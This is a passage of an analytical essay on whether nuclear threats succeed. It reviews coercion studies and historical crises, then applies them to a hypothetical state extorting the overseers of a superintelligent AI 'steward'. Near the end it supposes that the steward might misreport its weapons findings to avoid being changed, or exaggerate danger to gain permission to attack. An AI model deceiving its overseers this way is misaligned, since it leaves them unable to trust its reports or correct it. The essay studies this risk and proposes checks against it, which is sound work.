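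Threats by nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, and threats by other states 32%. When nuclear states threatened a country without nuclear weapons, they succeeded 16% of the time. Some of the gap between nuclear and other states could come from other differences, such as conventional strength or what was at stake. After adjusting for these, Sechser and Fuhrmann's model predicts a success rate of 29% for nuclear states and 41% for others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They conclude that nuclear weapons don't help threats succeed, but they don't conclude that the weapons make success less likely.

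The result held when they also counted partial compliance as success, and when they allowed for fighting in which the target lost fewer than 100 people. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017), a review of the book, reports that in a separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, nuclear states won concessions 35% of the time and other states 36%.

However, most of these were not nuclear threats. The data include the American demand that Iran release the embassy hostages in 1979, and South Africa's demands that its neighbours stop supporting anti-apartheid rebels. Nuclear states succeeded in seven crises, and Sechser and Fuhrmann find even an implied threat of nuclear attack in only two of them, Suez in 1956 and Cuba in 1962. So the figures measure whether owning a bomb makes a state's demands more persuasive, not whether threatening to use one does.

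Sechser and Fuhrmann looked closely at 19 cases. Nine were failures. Many people regard the other ten as successes, but Sechser and Fuhrmann found no "unequivocal" success among them, and all ten came early in the Cold War.

### Why a bomb is a poor tool for extortion

Sechser and Fuhrmann give three reasons for these failures. One is that a threat works best when the threatener could take what it wants anyway, since the target then gains nothing by holding out. A nuclear weapon cannot capture a city intact or rescue a hostage. In 2001 the United States demanded that Afghanistan hand over Osama bin Laden, and no nuclear strike would have helped find him.

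Another reason is that a state using a nuclear weapon to win a concession could expect sanctions, isolation and new enemies, some of whom might build nuclear weapons of their own. Perkovich considers this expected reaction the most important obstacle.

The last reason is that the threatener usually has too little at stake to accept such consequences. A government might use nuclear weapons to save itself from destruction, but few would do so over a disputed province.

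Some of these reasons apply to the 72-hour case better than others. A nuclear strike could not delete the inspection rule, and the state would probably suffer severe consequences for launching one. But the state has no conventional way to remove the rule either, and it may believe that the inspections threaten its survival. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that nuclear threats could work for a state with weak conventional forces or extremely high stakes, but they think such conditions are "exceedingly rare". A state that tries to extort a steward's overseers might well meet both conditions, so the 20% figure may be too low for it.

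### The case that nuclear superiority helps

Matthew Kroenig reached the opposite conclusion in 2013. He studied 52 pairs of opponents in 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons, and found that the state with more weapons was more likely to prevail. An earlier study by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, covering 79 pairs in 36 crises, found that nuclear states tended to prevail over states without nuclear weapons, but that this advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had them. *Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, describes both studies before offering its own account.

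Kroenig argues that the stronger of two nuclear states should be willing to take more risk in a crisis because it would lose less in a war. Each state can raise the danger of war and wait for the other to back down. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each side, and the stronger side would lose 10 in a nuclear war and the weaker side 50. The stronger side should be willing to accept up to a 1 in 11 (about 9%) risk of war, and the weaker side only 1 in 51 (about 2%). If both know this, the weaker side should back down first.

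Downes and Glaser object that extra warheads stop mattering once each side can absorb an attack and still destroy everything the other values. Each would then lose 50 in a war, and doubling one side's arsenal would not change either side's limit.

Sechser and Fuhrmann object that Kroenig took his crises from a general database in which about 85% of the crises contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The database records a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although neither had demanded anything of the other. Studies that use such data also tend to count the 1991 Gulf War as an American success, even though the United States had to fight to win because Iraq had rejected its ultimatum.

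Kroenig's side can reply that nuclear weapons affect every crisis, whether or not anyone mentions them. The American official Paul Nitze argued in 1956 that "the very fact of their existence" would influence all future wars. If he was right, a study limited to open threats would miss cases where a government gave way out of unspoken fear. That is possible, but Downes and Glaser examined the crises and concluded that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the course of most of them. By their definition, only 17% of Kroenig's cases and 12% of Sechser and Fuhrmann's involved a nuclear threat aimed at making the target do something.

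### Ten nuclear threats

Downes and Glaser count a case only if a nuclear state demanded a change and threatened to use a nuclear weapon, in words or by actions such as tests and alerts. They find ten such threats since 1945 and judge that three helped produce a concession.

| Threatener and target | Year | Demand | Did the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1945 | Surrender | Yes |
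| Soviet Union, Britain and France | 1956 | Leave the Suez Canal region | No; they left for other reasons |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1958 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| Soviet Union, Western powers | 1961 | Leave West Berlin | No |
| United States, Soviet Union | 1962 | Remove missiles from Cuba | Yes, in return for concessions |
| Soviet Union, China | June 1969 | Resume border talks | No |
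| Soviet Union, China | August 1969 | Resume border talks | Yes |
| United States, Soviet Union and North Vietnam | October 1969 | End the Vietnam War | No |
| United States, Egypt | 1973 | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No; Egypt complied for other reasons |
| India, Pakistan | 2001–02 | Stop supporting terrorists and hand over 20 suspects | No; Pakistan made only superficial concessions |

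Downes and Glaser argue that the facts that should make a nuclear threat believable often don't predict who will win, because both sides knew them before the crisis began. In theory, a threat is more believable if the threatener cares more about the issue than the target does, can do more damage than it would suffer, and has no easier way to get what it wants. But a government that expected to lose a nuclear confrontation would usually have conceded earlier. The governments still in the dispute when the nuclear threat comes tend to be evenly matched, and the outcome depends on what each then does to show its determination.

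Surprise changes this, because a target that never expected a nuclear threat had no chance to drop out beforehand. A threatener with a large nuclear advantage should therefore succeed more often. Japan in 1945 is the clearest example, since its leaders did not know that the atomic bomb existed. If Cuba also counts as a surprise, two of the four surprise threats worked, compared with one of the other six. That fits the theory, but ten cases are too few to confirm it. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026), a revised version, keeps the distinction between surprise threats and others.

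The 72-hour case is a surprise threat, because the overseers adopted the inspection rule without knowing of any hidden weapons. If they have no comparable way to hurt the state, the theory suggests that the threat is more likely than average to succeed. But the overseers don't know whether the state's weapons exist, whereas Japan's leaders had little doubt after Hiroshima that American atomic bombs were real.

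Some threats failed because the target hardly understood them. In October 1969 President Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping the Soviet Union would press North Vietnam to make peace. He hid the alert from the American public, kept it so limited that it looked like a bluff, and never clearly connected it to Vietnam. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes a CIA report from that month that found no sign of "acute concern" among the Soviets. The state in the 72-hour case avoids this mistake by saying exactly what it wants and when.

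### A refusal in Berlin and a concession in Beijing

In 1958 Khrushchev demanded that the United States, Britain and France withdraw their troops from West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The Soviet Union tested more than twenty nuclear weapons that autumn and stationed nuclear missiles in East Germany. Khrushchev revived the demand in 1961, and the Soviet Union then carried out about fifty more tests. In his statements, he threatened only to retaliate if the West used nuclear weapons first, but Downes and Glaser include both episodes because the tests and deployments backed up the demand.

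The Western powers refused both times, and their troops stayed. Khrushchev kept extending his deadlines and eventually dropped them. He also never signed a separate treaty with East Germany, which would have dared the Americans to force their way into the city. American officials could infer that he was reluctant to act, as a police negotiator can when a hostage-taker lets a deadline pass.

China gave in to a Soviet threat in 1969. That March, Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed river island and killed about thirty soldiers. China ignored Soviet requests for talks about the border. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites. Mao still refused to talk, probably because he believed the Soviets did not care much about the border.

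In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments, including the US government, how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. On 27 August, the director of the CIA told reporters about these inquiries, and China's leaders put Premier Zhou Enlai in charge of evacuating people and industry from the big cities. Mao warned that if the whole leadership stayed in Beijing, a single atomic bomb could kill them all. On 7 October, China agreed to talks without conditions.

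The Soviet Union may never have intended to strike. Michael Gerson, who wrote a detailed study of the crisis, found no evidence that its leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack. China may therefore have given in to a bluff. Still, the Soviet nuclear threats stopped, and China lost little by giving in. It had agreed only to talk, and it gave no ground on the border once the talks began.

China's decision has a rival explanation. During the crisis, Romanian diplomats reportedly relayed a message that Nixon wanted better relations with China, and some Chinese advisers thought that talking to Moscow would help achieve this. Downes and Glaser doubt that the message mattered much, since the Chinese notes of the key meeting do not mention it.

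The case gives some support to offering a hostile state talks instead of what it demands. But the Soviet Union had asked only for talks, while the state in the 72-hour case has asked for the inspection rule.

### Why the counts disagree

Researchers can classify the same nuclear threat as a success or a failure, as they have with the Suez crisis. In October 1956 Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalized the Suez Canal. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British prime minister asking what would happen if stronger states attacked Britain with "rocket weapons". Britain and France soon called off their assault. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data therefore record a Soviet success, although they doubt that the nuclear threat caused it. Downes and Glaser record a failure because the Soviet Union could not yet hit either country with nuclear weapons, British leaders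 were not very worried, and historians almost unanimously credit American economic pressure with ending the assault.

In their main count, Sechser and Fuhrmann treat the Soviet threat in the 1969 border crisis with China as a failure because there was some fighting before China complied, and they call it at best a "feeble" success. Downes and Glaser count it as a success because the Soviet Union got the talks it had asked for.

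With only ten threats, a few such judgements make a big difference. Downes and Glaser's success rate of 30% rises to 40% if Suez is counted as a success, and falls to 20% if China is counted as a failure. Leaving out the two vaguest threats, those of October 1969 and 1973, gives three successes in eight, or 38%. Even if everyone agreed on the cases and they were a random sample, three successes in ten would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%.

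People also disagree about which statements count as threats. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts, who counted any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used, found at least five American threats, including ones in 1973 and 1980.

Another difficulty is that researchers can study only the threats that states make. Suppose a nuclear state gets into 100 disputes. In 60 of them, the other government gives way because of the state's arsenal before hearing any threat. In the other 40, the state makes a threat, but the governments care so much about the issue that only 8 give way. Counting only the threats would give a success rate of 20%, although the state gets its way in 68 of the 100 disputes.

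Sechser and Fuhrmann checked whether nuclear states made threats only in the hardest disputes. If so, more of their demands should have concerned territory or who would rule a country, but 51% did, compared with 72% for other states. Downes and Glaser know of no case in which a government made a large concession before anyone had threatened it. They consider such a concession unlikely and think historians would have noticed one. Selection could also make threats look more effective than they are, because states may avoid threatening governments that seem determined to resist.

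### Russia's threats since 2022

Voice of America, the US government's broadcaster, counted 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, thinks only one of them was serious. He calls most of the others allusions, which remind people that Russia has nuclear weapons without suggesting it is about to use them. Russia also made gestures, such as a heavily filmed exercise of its strategic forces that President Putin attended days before the invasion, apparently to frighten Europeans.

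Perkovich proposes four questions for judging a verbal threat. Did it come from the leader who can order a launch? Does it contain a clear demand? Has the state suffered losses that meet its own stated conditions for nuclear use? Does the state need to act at once? For physical steps, he asks whether the state has kept them secret and made them hard to detect, whether they are rare and involve nuclear weapons, and whether they are better suited to an attack than to protecting the weapons. The more of these answers are yes, the more serious the threat.

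The serious threat came in September 2022, when Ukraine was driving Russian forces back around Kharkiv and Kherson. Putin said on 21 September that Russia would use every weapon it had to defend its territory, adding, "This is not a bluff." American intelligence agencies, which had intercepted Russian military communications, told President Biden there was up to a 50% chance of a nuclear attack on Ukrainian targets if Russian lines collapsed and Russia's hold on Crimea was in doubt.

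That estimate applied only if the collapse happened. If the chance of a collapse had been one in five, for example, the overall risk of an attack would have been at most 10%. Russia kept Crimea, so nobody found out whether the estimate was right. In late October, Putin said Russia had no need to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine.

It is also unclear whether Russia's threats worked. Some commentators think that Western governments fell for a bluff and gave Ukraine too little help, while others worry that ignoring Russia's warnings could lead to nuclear war. Putin's statement was mainly deterrence, meant to stop Ukraine and its allies from going further. Biden's government avoided nuclear threats of its own and worked to isolate Russia diplomatically. That November the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The overseers could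 similarly try to make the consequences of carrying out a threat worse for the state that made it, without conceding or threatening a city in return.

The ultimatum in the 72-hour case would look grave by Perkovich's questions. It presumably comes from the state's leader, makes a clear demand and sets a short deadline. Physical evidence is missing, and he suggests marking such gaps in grey on a colour-coded chart. His approach also exposes a problem for a state that displays a weapon to prove it isn't bluffing. Secret preparations are more alarming than public ones, because a government that means to attack has reason to hide its plans, so the display may look staged. The Soviet Union partly avoided this problem in 1969, because it was a leak about private conversations that frightened China. A state could arrange a similar leak.

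### Letters threatening American cities

Criminals have made far more nuclear demands than governments have. In October 1970 someone threatened to blow up Orlando, Florida, unless he received $1 million, according to Gizmodo. In May 1974 the FBI received a letter threatening to set off a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston unless the sender was paid $200,000. *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) recounts that a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had to assemble a group of scientists to look for the bomb. The threat was a false alarm, but the scientists lacked the equipment and organization to handle it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit*. The government then set up a permanent Nuclear Emergency Search Team, staffed from the weapons laboratories.

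The team's first task was usually to decide whether a threat was credible enough to justify a search. From 1977 the government paid for a project to improve these judgements. According to *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages* (1985), the project brought together specialists from the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, the Syracuse Research Corporation and RAND. They studied the letters for clues about the writer and for signs that he could carry out the threat, and they often decided that no search was needed.

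Two cases show the kinds of threats the assessors faced. In November 1975 someone signing himself "Fision" wrote to the president of the Union Oil Company, claiming to have hidden a 20-kiloton bomb on its property around Los Angeles. The team searched and found nothing, and the writer went to prison. In January 1979 an employee of a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, stole 150 pounds of uranium and threatened to send samples to newspapers and activists unless the company paid him. This threat was real, but the uranium was not enriched enough for a bomb. Murray Miron, a Syracuse University specialist in the psychology of language, analysed the letter.

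Between 1974 and 1996 the team evaluated more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and other incidents, and Richelson reports that only about a dozen required the team to deploy. Jenkins (1976) had argued in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* that hoaxes and minor incidents were much more likely than a nuclear explosion, because terrorists would gain little from mass killing and might lose supporters by it.

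Officials had little guidance on what to do if a nuclear threat turned out to be real. Blair and Brewer (1977) complained in *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs* that the United States had a clear policy for deterring nuclear war but no comparable doctrine for nuclear terrorism. Jenkins (1979) asked in *The Consequences of Nuclear Terrorism* why terrorists who were already seizing trains and aircraft might not one day hold a city hostage.

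The hoaxes did not show whether governments would keep a no-concessions policy under a nuclear threat, because officials never had to choose between paying and losing a city. Governments have broken no-concessions pledges in order to save a few dozen hostages, or even one, so it seems unlikely that they would have kept them if assessors had confirmed a working bomb in Boston, though this is an inference from much smaller cases. A government might still refuse, because giving in once would show every other group what it could get with a nuclear weapon.

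Past hoaxes would be a poor reason to dismiss a state's nuclear threat. An anonymous criminal has almost no chance of building a nuclear weapon, while a state that has run a nuclear programme might easily have hidden a few. The assessors' methods would also help less with a state, because its officials could write a technically convincing letter whether or not the weapons existed.

### What happened after a refusal

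Only one of the ten threats that Downes and Glaser list ended in a nuclear attack. After destroying Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, the United States warned Japan to expect more such attacks unless it surrendered. Japan had not surrendered by 9 August, when the United States destroyed Nagasaki. The Soviet Union attacked Japanese forces in Manchuria on the same day, and historians still argue about which event did more to cause the surrender. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

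Targets clearly refused five of the later threats: the two over Berlin, the one against China in June 1969, Nixon's alert and India's demands on Pakistan. The threatener carried out none of these. These cases don't show that q, the chance that a state carries out a refused threat, is close to zero. The table shows, for different values of q, the probability that five refusals in a row would pass without an attack if the cases were independent and alike.

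| Chance that the state carries out a refused threat (q) | Chance that five refusals all pass without an attack |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.45 | 5% |

In the earlier example, a million lives were at risk and conceding was expected to cause 20,000 deaths, so conceding did less harm in a single crisis whenever q was above 0.02. Five peaceful refusals are too few for the overseers to tell whether q is above or below that threshold. They would need about 150 refusals without an attack to be reasonably confident that it was below.

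The five cases also differ from one another. Governments tend to refuse the threats they find least convincing, as American officials did over Berlin, so the refused threats may have been safer to refuse than the ones that succeeded. Refusing a nuclear state can also lead to a conventional war. Sechser and Fuhrmann observe that nuclear states often fought one after their demands failed, as Britain did against Egypt in 1956.

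None of the states that made these threats wanted to change the rules of a world government. The Soviet Union wanted Western troops out of one city, and India wanted Pakistan to hand over 20 people. A state that wants the steward changed might care much more about succeeding, and so be readier to carry out its threat. The leaders who made these threats also went on governing after a refusal. Khrushchev could let a deadline pass and try again three years later. But a state that has just revealed hidden weapons to the overseers might expect the steward to search for them, and might use them first.

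## Could a state still threaten a world governed by a superintelligence?

The overseers have to choose between refusing and conceding only if the steward cannot stop the state from carrying out its threat. In the 72-hour case, they would not face that choice if the steward could find and disarm the hidden weapons before the deadline. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could do this. The closest research is on whether a lead in AI would let one country disarm another.

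### What a dominant steward could prevent

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an AI institution with "uncontested military and economic dominance" could stop anyone from overthrowing it. It could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people and, at the extreme, assign one to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting hardware that they think roughly matches a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. They note that computation has become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the annual cost would fall to $7 trillion in 8 to 26 years, and they expect AI to make the world much richer in the meantime.

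They doubt that the institution would need to go that far. It could plausibly just stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or settling space beyond its reach. A serious plot would also take many steps, any of which could expose it. If a weapons programme takes 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of being noticed, the programme stays secret only about 12% of the time.

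This argument is about whether the institution would survive. With copies of everything important spread around the world, only worldwide destruction could end it. A state that wants to extort the overseers, however, only has to be able to destroy one city. The steward would easily survive that, but the overseers might still change it to save the city.

The assumption of uncontested dominance also leaves out the hardest cases. Preventing people from building new weapons does not remove the ones they have already hidden, and a state that can still fire nuclear weapons is contesting the steward's dominance. Finnveden and colleagues say their main doubt is about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage if power were centralized enough.

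So the steward's dominance depends on whether it could overcome a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describe three ways to do this: destroy all the weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles. They doubt that AI will make any of these reliable, although they say very rapid progress could change that.

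### Finding every weapon

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them. Winter-Levy expects states to respond with jamming, decoys and recordings of submarine noise. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find them all.

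Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. AI is well suited to spotting these trucks in satellite images, partly because armies parade them in public, which provides pictures to train on. But a state can hide the trucks under netting or in tunnels, and build decoys. These measures are cheap and simple, so a state far behind in AI could still use them.

An attacker has to find every weapon at once. The table shows its chance of doing so if it is equally likely to find each weapon and each find is independent of the others.

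| Chance of finding each weapon | All of 3 weapons | All of 50 | All of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 0.5% | almost nil |
| 99% | 97% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 95% | 82% |

The state in the 72-hour case may have only a few weapons, which would make it much easier to disarm than Russia. But the steward doesn't know how many there are, so it could not be sure that it had found them all. The steward's inspectors have also missed them for years.

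In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that nuclear arsenals have been safe more because countering them is too expensive than because it is physically impossible. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then fill orbit with radar satellites that track missile trucks and detect submarine wakes. Laser satellites could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones could follow submarines once they were found.

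Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies give some reason to doubt the tenfold saving. Research and administration make up about half to two thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper production and components. Pimpale thinks this is possible because much of a component's price covers engineering and testing. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is pointing can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

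A superintelligent steward might do better than any of these forecasts predict by inventing methods nobody has thought of. Edward Geist of RAND argues that some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, warn against both underrating how much AI could change things and assuming that it could do anything.

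The rule the state wants deleted would give the steward the right to inspect sites inside the state's borders before any crisis, an advantage no country has over a nuclear rival.

### Blocking the order to fire

An attacker that cannot find every weapon might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy thinks AI is most likely to matter here through cyberattacks, though he finds it especially hard to judge whether they would succeed. Intruders would have to stay inside the network for a long time, risking discovery, and they could not test their software on the real target without appearing to start a war. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves are not connected to any network, although the systems that transmit launch orders might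 be vulnerable.

Pimpale agrees that an attacker probably couldn't hack the warning systems outright, but thinks AI could find flaws that would let the attacker confuse or delay them. A submarine-launched missile on a low path could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes, so a short delay might be enough.

Even a state whose leaders are dead or cut off may retaliate. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to fire if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) reports that accounts of how Perimeter worked differ. Most suggest that if it detected an attack and the General Staff did not respond, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.

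The state in the 72-hour case could put its weapons on a timer. Cutting its communications would not then stop the detonation, and might prevent its leaders from calling it off.

### Shooting down the missiles

A missile defence system may have to track hundreds of missiles flying at about 20 times the speed of sound and hit them in less than 30 minutes. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. An attacker can also add decoys, which usually cost much less than the interceptors needed to destroy them.

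Pimpale expects AI to make intercepting a missile cheaper than building one. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. The defender would have the advantage if an interceptor cost $100,000, but that would require a hundredfold fall in price. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would only make an interceptor cost as much as a missile.

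He points out that the defence would face only the missiles that survived a first strike. If a state has 200 warheads, the strike destroys 95% of them, and the defence stops 90% of the rest, one warhead still gets through on average. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none gets through is about 37%.

Some American strategists would consider this a great success, since losing one or two cities is much better than losing twenty. It would be little comfort to the overseers in the 72-hour case, where the state threatens only one city. The state also might not use a missile. Winter-Levy notes that a country facing perfect missile defences could smuggle small nuclear devices into enemy territory and leave them there. The steward would have to find those too.

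### A state that expects to lose its weapons

A steward that steadily got better at finding hidden weapons could provoke the threat it was trying to prevent. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI improves faster than states can adapt. A partial precedent is the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and the US Navy became quite good at tracking them.

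The earlier formula for what a threat is worth assumed that a state loses nothing by keeping quiet. That is no longer true if the steward will probably disarm it anyway. Let s be the chance that a quiet state loses its weapons, and D the cost to it of losing them. The threat now pays when aG − (1 − a)K is greater than −sD, which rearranges to

a > (K − sD) / (G + K).

The table sets G, K and D all at 10.

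| Chance that a quiet state loses its weapons (s) | Chance of concession above which the threat pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |

Overseers who conceded 20% of the time would deter the state if it thought its weapons were safe, but not if it thought it had a 90% chance of losing them.

Pimpale describes what a country might do if it expected this. It could build more weapons, but a rival with better AI might counter each one for less than it cost to build. It could sabotage the rival's AI, which would work only if the country acted early. It could also propose a treaty, though he thinks the leading country would have no reason to sign. The overseers would have a reason, because a treaty might prevent a desperate country from threatening a city.

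Goldstein and Salib expect some states to take more dangerous steps. A government might let more of its officers launch weapons, or install machines that launch them automatically. It might also threaten to detonate a large stockpile in a remote part of its own territory, which could cause a nuclear winter without launching a missile. Horowitz similarly thinks that states with less confidence in their ability to retaliate are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. These measures would make an accidental launch more likely even if no state attempted extortion.

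The steward might close the interval before the state noticed. Winter-Levy observes that other countries could see a fleet of underwater sensors, but might not know that an AI had become much better at analysing existing intelligence. But a state that expected such secret progress might make its threat as soon as anyone proposed building a steward.

### Iran and the Gulf's data centres

A state that cannot rely on nuclear weapons could still attack the machines the steward runs on. In 2026 Iran damaged data centres owned by companies from a much stronger country. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February. On 1 March Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, disrupting banking, payments and ride-hailing across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). DW's *Iran war highlights the vulnerabilities of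 AI data centers* (2026) reports that both sides struck commercial data centres.

Faye Simanjuntak of the Asia Society reports that on 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that they would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets" because they suspected the companies of helping American intelligence. On 3 April a spokesman released a video with satellite images of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. Tom's Hardware quotes him as threatening the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities. He said Iran would strike if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

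Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, made a similar threat in a CNN interview published on 29 November, saying that Iran could attack American companies' data centres in the region if Trump ordered new strikes. He predicted that this could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026), but experts told CNN that they doubted it (IBTimes UK, *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres*, 2026). Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the global data centre market by 2030, which would limit the damage from losing sites in the Gulf.

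These were threats of retaliation, meant to deter American attacks. Iran did not demand that OpenAI or anyone else change an AI. Its demands concerned the Strait of Hormuz, which it had blocked to shipping. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* says Iran's seven conditions for reopening the strait include an end to the war, sanctions and the American blockade. The episode is therefore evidence about how exposed data centres are and how their owners respond to threats, but not about whether such threats would get an AI changed.

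Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to create hesitation about the UAE's AI projects with its March strikes. The UAE does seem to be changing its plans, but not abandoning them. Six unnamed people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), that the country would probably build a network of sites instead of the single 5-gigawatt, ten-square-mile campus it had planned. Some sites could be underground, the design may include air defences and blast-resistant concrete, and officials were considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase of the original campus, Stargate UAE, would go ahead with some extra protection. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, and G42, the Emirati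 company leading the project, said that work was progressing as planned.

Dispersal makes each attack less useful. If the UAE divided the 5 gigawatts equally among 20 sites, Iran would remove only 5% of the capacity by destroying one. A steward could spread its hardware over the whole world. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would then fail, because it depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, but dispersal would protect the steward better than the people who rely on it. The March strikes interrupted payments for a day without coming close to defeating the United States. A state that could not disable the steward could still threaten to cut a city's hospitals off from it.

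### Trusting the steward's assessment

Better intelligence would help the overseers most if the state were bluffing. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the state has weapons, and a 20% chance that a state with weapons would detonate them if refused. The overall chance of detonation after a refusal is then 10%, as in the earlier example, so refusing leads to 100,000 expected deaths and conceding to 20,000. The steward then investigates and reports that there are no weapons. If its findings are right 99% of the time, the chance that the weapons exist falls to 1%. Refusing now leads to 2,000 expected deaths, so the overseers should refuse.

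However, the state has demanded a change to the steward, and a steward that wanted to avoid the change would have a reason to report no weapons even if it found some. If the overseers put the chance of such a bias at 20%, the same report leaves a 17% chance that the weapons exist. Refusing then leads to about 35,000 expected deaths, so conceding is again the less harmful choice. With these numbers, the overseers should refuse on the basis of the report only if they put the chance of bias below about 10%.

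The steward would probably have a stronger reason to mislead them if the state had demanded new goals or dissolution instead of the deletion of one rule. A report that the weapons were real would be easier to believe, because it would make a concession more likely. But a steward that wanted permission to attack the state might exaggerate the danger.

Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI that claimed to be certain where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether he would be sure enough to act on it. Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, and sometimes too little after it has improved. In 1983 a Soviet warning system showed an American nuclear attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. The overseers might likewise need to overrule the steward, but they might lose a city if the steward was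 right.

The overseers could check some of the steward's claims. If it said it had found a weapon, people could go and look, though this might alarm the state. If it said there was no weapon, they could not check that in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could consult a reset copy of an AI, or take a majority vote among many systems with slightly different backgrounds. The overseers could show the evidence to a copy saved before the threat, without telling it what the state had demanded. This would remove a bias caused by the demand, but not one that the copy already had. A separate AI from different designers would be more independent, though it might be less capable.

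An honest steward could also be mistaken. Lalwani cites Geist's argument that AI could help armies deceive their enemies as well as find them. A state could plant false evidence that it had weapons, or that it had none.

### The cost of preventing every threat

If the steward found the weapons, the overseers would have to decide whether to let it attack them. Suppose there are three, the steward has a 95% chance of disabling each, and the state will fire any that survive, killing a million people. The steward has an 86% chance of disabling all three, so attacking leads to about 143,000 expected deaths. Refusing and waiting would lead to 200,000, because the overseers now know the weapons exist and still expect the state to detonate them after one refusal in five. Attacking is better than refusing if the steward's chance of disabling each weapon is above about 93%, but better than conceding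 only if that chance is above 99.3%. A successful attack would also prevent the state's later threats, which could justify a somewhat greater risk.

The attack itself could kill people. Pimpale estimates that precise, low-yield nuclear weapons could disarm a country while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and he thinks leaders would be more willing to order such a strike. If there were only a few hidden weapons, the steward might be able to disable them with conventional bombs or saboteurs and kill far fewer people. The overseers might still refuse to approve it. Winter-Levy notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the Americans had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not accept it.

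Preventing every threat would also require the steward to watch for much more than nuclear weapons. A state could threaten to poison a reservoir or murder an overseer's children, and a few people with ordinary tools could do either. The milder surveillance that Finnveden and colleagues describe, which is limited to weapons that could destroy the institution, would not detect such plots. Detecting them might require something close to an AI watching each person. Finnveden and colleagues point out that any civilization may need extensive surveillance to prevent worldwide destruction, so only the surveillance beyond that is added to prevent extortion.

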